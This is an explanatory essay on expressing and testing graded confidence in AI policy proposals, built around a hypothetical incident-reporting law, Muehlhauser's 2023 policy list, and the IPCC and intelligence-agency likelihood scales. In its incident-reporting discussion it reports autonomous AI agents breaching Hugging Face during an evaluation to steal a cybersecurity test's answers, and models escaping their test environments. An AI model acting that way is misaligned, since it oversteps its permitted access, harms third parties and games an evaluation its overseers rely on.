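# How to state, test and act on graded confidence in AI policy proposals

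## What graded confidence is and why AI policy needs it

Graded confidence means stating how sure one is of a claim instead of simply asserting or denying it. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain does this, and so does a doctor who thinks a diagnosis is likely but wants another test. In AI policy, the claims are about interventions, which are actions meant to change how people develop or use AI, such as a law, a technical standard or a grant to promote either. An official voting on a bill or a foundation officer reviewing a grant application can back the intervention now, reject it or wait, and usually has to choose with little evidence of what it would do.

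The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave people exposed in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for the most capable AI models, as a partial way out, because the law should generate evidence for later policy. Legislators still had to decide on SB 53 before any of that evidence existed.

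### Four questions about one law

Suppose a government is considering a bill that would require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents to a public office within a fixed number of days. An incident might be the theft of a model, or an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. The bill and every number attached to it below are invented, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws with incident reporting.

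Someone who is "fairly confident in the incident-reporting law" could be answering any of these questions:

1. Will the legislature adopt it?
2. If it does, will the law work as intended, so that companies report the incidents that matter and the office can use the reports?
3. How large will the effect on accidents and misuse be?
4. Could the effect be harmful on balance?

California's experience shows how widely the answers can differ. On adoption, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, dates the proposal to 7 January 2025 and the enactment to 29 September.

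Whether the law works as intended is a separate question. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The definition is narrow. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists model tampering, theft or loss of control that leads to death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

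In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had caused the breach during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). About 700 agents took part in the attack, in effect to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, the news site Mission Local reported. In August a state emergency official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state law SB 53. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public anyway.

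This gap between adopting a policy and having it work is common. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have implemented some of the others without leaving a public record, so the true share may be higher. The figure is still a reason to doubt that signing a requirement ensures it is carried out.

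There is almost no evidence on the size of the effect. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and similar laws would affect actual risks. Mandatory reporting might also cause harm, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard, and a file of unpatched weaknesses is a target for theft. Both harms are conjectures, though the statute reflects a concern similar to the second. According to Goodwin, officials must consider the risks to cybersecurity, trade secrets and public safety before they share reports.

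Keeping the questions separate also helps prevent an arithmetic error. If an analyst gives the hypothetical bill a 50% chance of adoption and a 60% chance of working once adopted, the chance that it is adopted and works is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Calling the bill "more likely than not to work" is fair if it refers to the bill's chance of working once adopted, but badly misleading if readers take it to mean the overall chance.

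### Credence, evidence and calibration

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as a 50% chance that the legislature will pass the bill. *Strength of evidence* is how much good evidence supports that judgement. Two people can have the same credence even if one has much stronger evidence for it.

Suppose two analysts each estimate the chance that a developer will file its next incident report on time, using the share of past reports that were on time. Analyst A has found five past reports, three of them on time, and Analyst B has found a hundred, sixty of them on time, so both say 60%. Then five more reports come in, all late. A's estimate falls to 30% (three in ten), while B's falls only to 57% (sixty in 105). A reader who saw only the original 60% could not have known that A's estimate was much more sensitive to new data than B's. The difference also affects decisions,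 since a funder relying on A might sensibly pay for more data first, while one relying on B would gain little from doing so.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match results. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of twenty bills is well calibrated if about fourteen pass. If only nine pass, events given 70% have happened 45% of the time, and readers should discount the forecaster's next such figure. Calibration can be measured only over many judgements. This is a difficulty for AI policy, where a person can build a record on bills, which legislatures settle every year, but hardly any record on catastrophes.

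*Sign uncertainty* is doubt about whether an intervention would help or harm on balance. Suppose an analyst gives the reporting law a 60% chance of reducing harm, a 25% chance of changing nothing and a 15% chance of making matters worse. A reader told only that the law has a 60% chance of helping cannot tell how much of the remaining 40% is a chance of making matters worse.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

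A car insurer does not know which customers will crash next year, but its long records give a crash rate for drivers of a given age that is steady enough to set a premium. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this calculable risk from uncertainty that nobody can calculate, and the modern idea of *deep uncertainty* descends from his distinction. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes.

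The reporting law can raise all of these at once. Experts may disagree about whether mandatory reports make companies more careful or more secretive, which is a dispute about the causal model. They have no settled probability for a severe accident in the next ten years. Someone who values early access to new medicines will weigh a slower release differently from someone who mainly fears a catastrophe. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that the technology underlying all of this has no single agreed trajectory, even to 2030.

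A model can also go wrong by leaving something out. Most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel ignored cheap airlines and the price cuts ferry companies would make in response to the tunnel, and more decimal places would not have corrected those omissions. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than planners had predicted.

The argument for giving probabilities is that anyone who must choose behaves as if some probability were true, and it is better to state it openly. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, objects on practical grounds that advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways in which "predict-then-act" planning fails: the parties cannot agree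 on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they settle on a forecast and the plan fails when the future departs from it.

Whether the reporting law will be adopted is near the insurer's end of the spectrum, because there are many bills with recorded outcomes, so a single percentage works well. The law's effect on catastrophes a decade away is near the other end. A credence about that effect can still be honest, but it needs a wide range and a check against several different futures.

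### Why the evidence stays thin

The worst harms are rare, so evidence about whether a policy prevents them accumulates slowly. Suppose that a severe AI accident happens on average once in ten years without the reporting law, and that an analyst thinks it equally likely that the law halves this rate or does nothing. Five years then pass without a severe accident. If accidents occur at random and at a steady average rate, the chance of this is e^(−0.5), about 61%, if the law does nothing, and e^(−0.25), about 78%, if it halves the rate. The analyst's credence that the law works should therefore rise from 50% to only 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.61), or about 56%.

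Smaller incidents and near misses are more common, and people could learn from them faster if anyone recorded them consistently. Bengio and colleagues say the lack of incident reporting and monitoring is one reason it is hard to tell how well current safety practices reduce risk. A reporting law would supply some of the missing data. It would also make incident counts from before and after the law hard to compare, because the number of known incidents will tend to jump when reporting begins, whatever happens to the actual number.

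A drug trial measures a drug's effect by comparing patients who get it with patients who don't. Regulators of frontier AI seldom have a comparison group like this. A few models underpin applications across many industries and countries, so a developer that changes its procedures to satisfy California has probably changed them for customers in Texas too, in which case Texas can't serve as a control group. New York and Illinois also don't provide independent trials if their laws bind largely the same companies.

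The best AI systems also improve from month to month, Bengio and colleagues observe, while major legislation takes years. They give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to gain capability by spending more computation when the model is in use, which such a threshold may miss. SB 53 was quick by legislative standards, but California's duty to publish anonymised annual summaries of the incident reports starts only on 1 January 2027, almost two years after the bill was introduced. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) calls evidence about AI "perishable", and a finding about the models of 2025 may be out of date by the time an evaluator publishes it.

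Finally, companies and governments respond to a policy while others are trying to measure its effects. Some firms may move to escape strict rules, and others change their minds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that the safety rules Newsom ordered in September 2026 revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. By November the state was recommending wider incident reporting, citing dozens of recent cases of models escaping their test environments (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Anyone forecasting SB 53's effects in 2025 would have had to allow for proposals to rewrite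 it within fourteen months of its enactment.

Institutions in other fields have often learned by making mistakes and correcting them. Mengesha doubts that they can do this with frontier AI, because the potential harms are growing and the time to respond is shrinking.

Analysts still have evidence to work with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts theory, modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence for policy, along with observed harm, and draws on the record of seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation. Such evidence can reasonably change how confident an analyst is in a claim. It is weaker than a direct measurement, because someone has to argue that AI resembles the older case in the relevant respects, so a candid analyst will give it less weight.

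### What a grade adds to a yes or no

"Will it work?" and "Should we do it?" can have opposite answers, so saying only "I doubt it will work" doesn't settle how to vote. Suppose the reporting law would cost $10 million to run and would, if it works, prevent harm worth $50 million. Ignoring any chance of damage, the law is worth passing if the credence that it will work is above 20%, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. An official whose credence is 30% expects the law to fail but should still vote for it. Now add a 15% chance that the law backfires at a cost of $40 million. The expected gain becomes 15 − 6 − 10, or minus $1 million, so the same official should vote against it.

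Grades also make it easier to see where people disagree. Two officials who oppose the bill may find that one doubts it will pass and the other fears it will backfire, and no single amendment would satisfy both. Grades can also be checked, unlike "we had concerns", which fits any outcome. After the vote, a colleague can compare the stated 50% with what happened, across this bill and many others.

Stating graded confidence goes wrong when the caveats don't affect any decision. "Effects may vary" and "more research is needed" are true of every policy. One test is to delete the caveat and ask whether the reader would then spend a different sum, amend the bill or watch for something else. If not, the caveat is there to protect the author. "We would withdraw support if the law had no protection for confidential reports" passes this test because a funder who reads it knows which clause to check.

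An unsupported precise number is as bad as a vague caveat. An analyst who puts the reporting law's chance of success at 73% should be able to say why the figure is not 60%, and what would bring it down to 50%. Otherwise the figure is a guess that looks like a measurement. Editors who cut vague caveats tend to get invented percentages instead, and cutting those tends to bring the caveats back. A plain phrase such as "probably, on weak evidence" is often better than either, if writer and reader agree on what "probably" means.

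The analyst starts with a provisional proposal, attaches degrees of confidence to it, and estimates what the policy would change. The analyst then corrects this first view using expert judgement, the scores of past forecasts and tests against several possible futures. The last step is to decide how to divide the money and when to act, and both decisions can change as evidence arrives.

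## Write a provisional proposal whose caveats a reader can use

A provisional proposal recommends an intervention its author is still unsure about. Its caveats should show readers what the author doubts and what they could do about those doubts. Many caveats are too general for that, including several in a much-discussed list from April 2023.

In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. It lists measures he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two years earlier, he had written that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly help.

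Four of the ideas would have the government control exports of the most capable models, license their development, require strict information security, and require safety tests, some of them run by an independent auditor. Three concern hardware: security features on advanced chips, a register of those chips with licences for large clusters, and a means of shutting down clusters and training runs quickly. Two would fund research, one on making AI systems safe and understandable and the other on defending them against theft. The remaining three are a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers can cooperate on safety, clearer liability for harm, and incident reporting.

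### What each caveat qualifies

Muehlhauser put most of his caveats before the list, and they qualify quite different things.

| Subject of the caveat | What Muehlhauser wrote | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view it is | The opinions are his own and not Open Philanthropy's. He also sits on the board of the AI company Anthropic, unpaid and without shares. | Avoid treating the list as a guide to what Open Philanthropy will fund, and look harder at ideas that affect Anthropic. |
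| Strategic picture | Transformative AI could bring enormous benefits, but a risk to humanity's existence is plausible and urgent. | Discount the list if this picture seems wrong. |
| Scrutiny | None of the ideas has had enough, though all have had more than the post shows. | Pay for more analysis, without knowing which idea needs it most. |
| Net harm | Any of the ideas could turn out harmful on balance, even if the strategic picture is right. | Very little, because he seldom names a way in which this could happen. |
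| Missing detail | As far as he knows, none is ready for immediate implementation. | Pay for drafting before paying for lobbying. |
| Political feasibility | Some ideas are more feasible than others, and politics can shift quickly. | Nothing, because he does not say which. |

The disclosure about Anthropic is useful because a reader can check it against each idea. A licence to develop frontier models, for example, would burden Anthropic but might also keep out smaller rivals. The caveat about the strategic picture is less useful because it covers all twelve ideas equally, and Muehlhauser did not mark which ones depend on that picture. Someone who finds human extinction far-fetched could still want incident reporting or liability for financial losses, but would have much less reason to want emergency power switches in data centres.

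He included better warnings in his descriptions of some of the ideas. He noted that money for AI safety research can widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control if the funder defines the research areas badly. A funder can use that warning to write a more precise call for applications. He also thought that information security rules would be hard to implement without a licensing system, so an official who sees no chance of licensing should be less confident in the security rules.

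Even a two-word qualification can matter. The day after publication, Muehlhauser added a paragraph that justified ambitious regulation partly by expert opinion. In a copy that circulated that week, half of "the experts" see a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI. In the version on Open Philanthropy's website, they are "survey-responding" experts. People who answer a survey about AI risk may be more or less worried than those who ignore it, and the qualification lets a reader allow for that.

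The most carefully graded judgement in the document is in a footnote about policies Muehlhauser left out. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured subsidies for US chip factories and public funding for AI research. After recent analyses, he weakly expected both to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could lead him to favour them again. He thought high-skill immigration might be an exception because it relocates talent instead of creating it, but he noted that skilled workers may speed up AI more in the US than they would elsewhere.

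A reader learns from these few sentences which way Muehlhauser leans, how strongly, what changed his mind and where the argument is weakest. Someone with evidence that chip subsidies do not speed up AI would know that it bears directly on his view. He does not explain all of this for any of the twelve ideas in the main text.

### What the list leaves out

A funder with money for one project would struggle to choose from the list. Muehlhauser put the ideas in no particular order, gave no separate degree of confidence for any of them, and withheld most of his reasoning.

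"Tentatively" could describe a wide range of probabilities. If he gave each idea an 80% chance of helping, he should expect two or three of the twelve to fail (12 × 0.2 = 2.4). If he gave each a 55% chance, he should expect five or six to fail (12 × 0.45 = 5.4). A funder who expected half the list to fail would want to examine the ideas separately before paying anyone to promote them as a package.

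Muehlhauser did specify that the ideas would reduce existential risk "in expectation", meaning on average, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Like the reporting law discussed earlier, an idea can meet this standard even if it will probably fail. Readers who miss the phrase will think he expressed more confidence than he did.

The economist Tyler Cowen soon published a critical response, which a reader copied into the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Muehlhauser's list. Cowen could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally. But he did not know how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended for chip tracking, licensing, information security and testing, or who would apply it. He also could not tell what it would mean to restrict access to a model's API, the channel through which other software uses the model. These complaints arose because the list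 lacked detail, and a paragraph on each idea might have settled them.

No amount of detail would have resolved other objections. Cowen opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for what people do with it. He expected compulsory security features on chips to drive activity underground, and thought they pointed towards "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. The two men were partly discussing different things here, because Muehlhauser had limited the idea to cutting-edge chips and Cowen asked whether he could still bring in a computer from Mexico. Cowen also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list.

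He also asked why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations but left the government's AI subsidies alone. The footnote on subsidies partly answers this, though Muehlhauser did not propose cutting any. A view that bears on an obvious objection should be in the main text, where a critic will see it.

Friendlier readers wanted the arguments. Vasco Grilo quoted the caveat about the missing reasoning and asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share any of it. Another reader, MathiasKB, asked for a separate post on each idea, so that people with different perspectives could criticise it. Andre Ferretti set up prediction markets on whether the US would adopt each idea by 2028, which could estimate the probability that a policy would be adopted but not the probability that it would do any good.

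Muehlhauser explained that he was publishing anyway because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. He wrote that the post was not intended to convince anyone and shouldn't, and he invited people with relevant skills or money to help develop the ideas. The list suits that purpose because a researcher looking for a project needs leads more than proof, but it is a poor basis for deciding how to vote or whether to fund a campaign for a law.

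### Reasoning transparency

Muehlhauser had written a guide to this problem in December 2017. In *Reasoning Transparency*, Muehlhauser argued that an analysis should help readers work out how far to change their own views in response to it. He made three main recommendations to authors:

- Open with a summary of the main conclusions, linked to the parts that support them.
- Point out which considerations matter most to those conclusions.
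- State how confident you are in each major claim and what support you have for it.

The support for a claim can be careful study of research that the author is qualified to judge, a quick skim of research that the author can barely follow, an expert's opinion, a simple argument or a vague impression from conversations. Muehlhauser considers all of these acceptable if the author says which one applies. In a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote that a wearable sleep monitor "supposedly" agrees well with laboratory measurements, and added that he had not checked. He guessed that a large clinical trial would cost $20 million to $50 million, and said that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be off by a factor of ten.

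Authors should also disclose how much checking they did. Muehlhauser gives the example of a review whose author disclosed spending less than an hour on it. The author had looked only at systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and then searched briefly for articles that challenged them. Knowing this helps readers judge how far to rely on the conclusion. Without the disclosure, they might assume the review took a month.

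Muehlhauser criticised his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that he had relied mainly on randomised trials. A critic who found a mistake in the other evidence could not have told whether it affected the conclusion. An author creates the same problem in a policy proposal by listing eight arguments for a law without saying that they would drop the proposal if one particular argument failed.

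All this takes time. The charity evaluator GiveWell supported its review of the Against Malaria Foundation with 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thought that being so thorough would not be worth the effort for most analysts. An author can also describe weak evidence honestly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and Muehlhauser warned readers not to assume that his own probabilities were well calibrated.

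Judged by this guidance, his 2023 list is honest but incomplete. An author may say that the reasoning would take too long to explain, which is roughly what he did. But he did not distinguish ideas based on detailed expert work from those based on a hunch. In minutes, he could have added a phrase to each idea, such as "from conversations with a few chip specialists".

### Two later formats

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, responded for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, with 23 recommendations. In a shorter version, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, admitted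 that they were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They therefore chose measures by five criteria. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
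5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Muehlhauser warned that his ideas depended on a strategic picture, but he did not address this problem. Fist and colleagues addressed it with their criterion about low costs or clear benefits, looking for measures that would be worth having even if their main worry proved mistaken. For example, they recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. A reader who doubts that AI will soon automate its own development could still support that budget, because the same staff would help the government understand other AI risks.

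However, Fist and colleagues present all 23 measures as meeting the criteria and give no separate confidence for each, which hides large differences between them. Few people would expect much harm from better-funded testing, but tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which are also among the 23, are much riskier.

Nick Marsh had put chip export controls in a different category in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project in December 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He endorsed only two near-term priorities for the US government: to understand AGI development better and to prepare for a possible agreement with China. To pursue them, he proposed a temporary joint committee of Congress with the power to subpoena AI companies, a register of advanced chips, and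 a plan for refitting data centres so they could run approved models but not train new ones.

Marsh then listed five policies in which he had low confidence and named a way each could go wrong. Highly secure data centres would make it harder to steal a model, but might also hide a dangerous acceleration in AI from outsiders. Export controls on chips would deny China computing power, but they encourage smuggling, which would make an agreement harder to verify, and they push China to build its own chip industry. He was somewhat more hopeful about controls on chipmaking equipment. Preparing to sabotage rival data centres might provoke an attack, and a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI might concentrate power.

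He did the same for a policy he supported, recruiting AI experts into the federal government. He conceded that it could do net harm by making bad regulation more likely or by helping the executive branch concentrate power. He thought this was a minor concern, partly because the US is fairly resistant to coups and partly because much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. Because he gave these reasons, a reader who thinks the US is more vulnerable to coups can see which step of the argument to reject.

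The two documents disagree about how a longer US lead would affect negotiations with China, and the labels "low-regret" and "low-confidence" don't explain why. Fist and colleagues estimate that the US has about ten times China's AI computing power and could have well over a hundred times as much with tighter controls. They think a longer lead would buy time for safety work and give the US more leverage in negotiations. Marsh thinks the effect on negotiations depends on who is reluctant. If China is, American strength may persuade it to negotiate. If both countries already want a deal, making a race safer for the US could leave fewer terms that both would accept. An official deciding on export controls therefore needs to judge how much each government wants an agreement, and a credence for that claim would be more useful than another general statement of support.

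In a footnote, Muehlhauser objected to subsidies because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. The same objection could apply to two other recommendations by Fist and colleagues, which would speed up the supply of electricity and the construction of data centres.

Marsh's format has its own weaknesses. His endorsements depend heavily on the belief that an international agreement would be far safer than a race, and his one numerical comparison is garbled. He wrote that existential risks are "at least half as likely" under an international slowdown as under a US government effort to stay ahead. Taken literally, that allows the risks to be equal, although the context shows he meant at most half. His short list is still easier to act on than Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, because a reader can see where Marsh is confident and what he fears. Fist and colleagues are more useful to a legislator,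 because they often name the relevant bill.

### Incident reporting as a graded proposal

Muehlhauser's tenth idea was to require "certain kinds of AI incident reporting". The aim was to track harms and close calls so that people could adapt quickly. He compared the requirement with the rules for aviation and data breaches, and suggested that regulators could keep many reports confidential. He left open which incidents would count, how likely companies were to comply and what could go wrong.

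Fist and colleagues give more specific examples. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, covers models that a company uses only internally. They think these bills would be effective in mandating disclosure to the government. That judgement is about legal duties, not about whether disclosure would prevent accidents.

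A graded version of the hypothetical reporting law might read as follows. The author and credences are invented, and the credences match those used earlier for the same bill.

- Scope: Developers of frontier AI must tell a public office, within 72 hours of discovery, about any theft of a model and any case in which an AI agent breaks into computers. The duty applies to models in internal use, and whether or not anyone is hurt.
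- Mechanism: The office looks for patterns in the confidential reports and warns other developers, who fix the same weakness before it causes a worse accident.
- Strongest objection: The law may add little, because companies disclose serious incidents anyway. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face breach, although California's law did not require it. The author replies that OpenAI came forward five days after the victim did, and that an incident with no outside victim might stay secret.
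- Main way it could backfire: Companies look less hard for incidents so that they have less to report. Mostly for this reason, the author sees a 15% chance that the law does more harm than good, and would add a minimum standard of monitoring to the bill.
- Author's interests: The author's employer has given money to groups that campaign for the law. The author owns no shares in AI companies.

The author's confidence needs more than one number, because the proposal works only if several things happen in turn.

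| Link | Credence | Support, and how much checking the author did |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature adopts the bill. | 50% | Several states have passed similar laws. The author counted comparable bills but spoke to no legislators. |
| If so, companies find and report most of the incidents that matter. | 80% | Analogy with laws on data breaches. The author skimmed two reviews of how well companies comply. |
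| If so, the office's warnings lead developers to fix weaknesses. | 75% | A guess after three conversations with former regulators. |

If adopted, the law has a 60% chance of working (0.8 × 0.75). Writing out the links shows that the claim about the office's warnings has the least support, and much of the conclusion depends on it.

Suppose, as before, that the law costs $10 million to run, prevents $50 million of harm if it works and causes $40 million of damage if it backfires. With a 60% chance of working and a 15% chance of backfiring, the expected gain from adopting it is 30 − 6 − 10, or $14 million. A reader who knows that the office will have no technical staff might lower the last credence from 75% to 40%. The law's chance of working then falls to 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, and the expected gain falls to 16 − 6 − 10, or zero.

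A caveat is worth keeping if deleting it would change what the reader does. Without "This depends on the office having technical staff", a legislator might pass the law with no budget for staff, and a foundation might fund a campaign when it should have funded training. Deleting "The law may have unintended consequences" would change nothing, so the author should replace it with the specific fear that companies will look less hard for incidents.

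Which caveats are useful depends on who is reading. A remark that the bill is unlikely to pass this year may be useless to an engineer designing the reporting form but decisive for a funder choosing between a campaign now and more research first. An author who knows which decision the proposal is for can put the caveats that affect that decision near the top and the others in a note. A full proposal would also describe the evidence that would make the author revise it.

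## Express confidence in words, numbers or ranges

An author who gives the reporting law a 60% chance of working could instead call it "likely" to work, or put the chance between 40% and 75%. Readers will draw different conclusions from each version, and for some decisions only one is useful. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors have worked for decades on how to express confidence, and all three groups ended up with more than one scale.

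### Words tied to percentages

In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a CIA official who had worked on the estimate, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts seven standard terms tied to percentages in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also has seven main terms, listed in its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010).

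| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC likelihood scale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

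The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A law with a 60% chance of working is "likely" to work under Directive 203 but only "about as likely as not" to work on the IPCC's scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". If an AI policy paper uses "likely" without naming a scale, readers have to guess which range it means.

Both organisations grade the evidence separately from the likelihood. ODNI asks analysts how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. That confidence depends on their sources, logic and understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", for example, may remember only "high confidence" and "attack".

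ODNI also wants analysts to explain why they are uncertain. The National Intelligence University says the pre-war estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes from October 2002, like others, used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by ordering reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. The 2007 version of Directive 203 then required analysts to give the basis for each confidence level.

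The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. To choose a level, it first judges the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts (low, medium or high), and then combines the two. There is no formula for combining them. Canada in Changing Climate, a climate assessment that borrowed the scales, describes the boundaries between levels as "fuzzy" in *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*.

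In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the working group on cutting emissions described in words how much evidence and agreement supported its findings, and gave no likelihoods. It judged that this suited the social sciences and economics it was reviewing. Someone assessing AI laws relies on much the same kind of research.

Even IPCC authors don't apply the two scales uniformly. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of IPCC authors from different disciplines. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others and followed it more often. Respondents also gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the two scales are supposed to measure different things.

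### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Medicine grades evidence separately from recommendations, a distinction that matters even more for policy. GRADE, a system that many panels use to write clinical guidelines, rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and recommendations as strong or weak (some panels say "conditional" instead of "weak"). Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the grade for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

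The strength of the recommendation also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, on costs and on what patients value. A patient taking the blood thinner warfarin who starts bleeding into the brain should get treatment to reverse the drug, although the evidence that this limits the bleeding is weak. The patient may die without it, and the treatment has modest risks. GRADE's developers accept a strong recommendation on weak evidence in five situations:

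- The condition threatens the patient's life, and the treatment might help.
- The benefit is doubtful but the harm is well established, so the panel recommends against the treatment.
- Two treatments appear equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two treatments are known to be equally good, and one may be more dangerous or expensive.
- A treatment might cause a catastrophe.

Suppose an office that receives AI incident reports could encrypt them for $200,000, and that a leak would do $40 million of damage. Encryption pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a leak by half a percentage point, because 0.005 × $40 million is $200,000. An analyst could strongly recommend it without studying leaks from such offices.

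Good evidence can also lead to a weak recommendation. It might show that a 24-hour deadline brings faster reports with more mistakes. Officials who want early warnings would favour the deadline, and those who want reliable statistics would oppose it, so the analyst could make only a weak recommendation.

Panels can abuse the freedom to make strong recommendations on weak evidence. In 2014 Alexander and colleagues reviewed 289 strong recommendations by the World Health Organization and found that more than half rested on evidence graded low or very low. An author who makes such a recommendation should say why, for example because the measure is cheap or the harm is irreversible. The urgency of the problem isn't enough, because it is also a reason to fund some other measure.

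### What readers make of the words

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested Directive 203's vocabulary in an online experiment with 924 people. Participants read statements containing the terms and gave the probabilities they thought the writer meant. When they saw only the words, their interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time on average. When the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. A link to the full table and a pop-up note with the range were much less effective, presumably because readers didn't use them. A glossary at the back of a policy report will probably do no better.

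Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found something similar for the IPCC's terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so their estimates were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Adding the numerical ranges brought their estimates closer to the official meanings and helped them distinguish the terms.

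In an early survey, 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers agreed fairly well about what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not about "possible" or many verbs that express uncertainty. A claim like "This law could reduce accidents" therefore conveys almost nothing about probability.

A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments argues in The Cipher Brief that the official scale requires more precision than anyone has, and that few assessments use it. The complaint about precision is overstated, since the directive's middle bands are 10 to 25 points wide, but the complaint about use is harder to dismiss. Still, the same writer added a percentage in brackets after calling analysts "quite unlikely" to use the scale, and that format worked best in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues.

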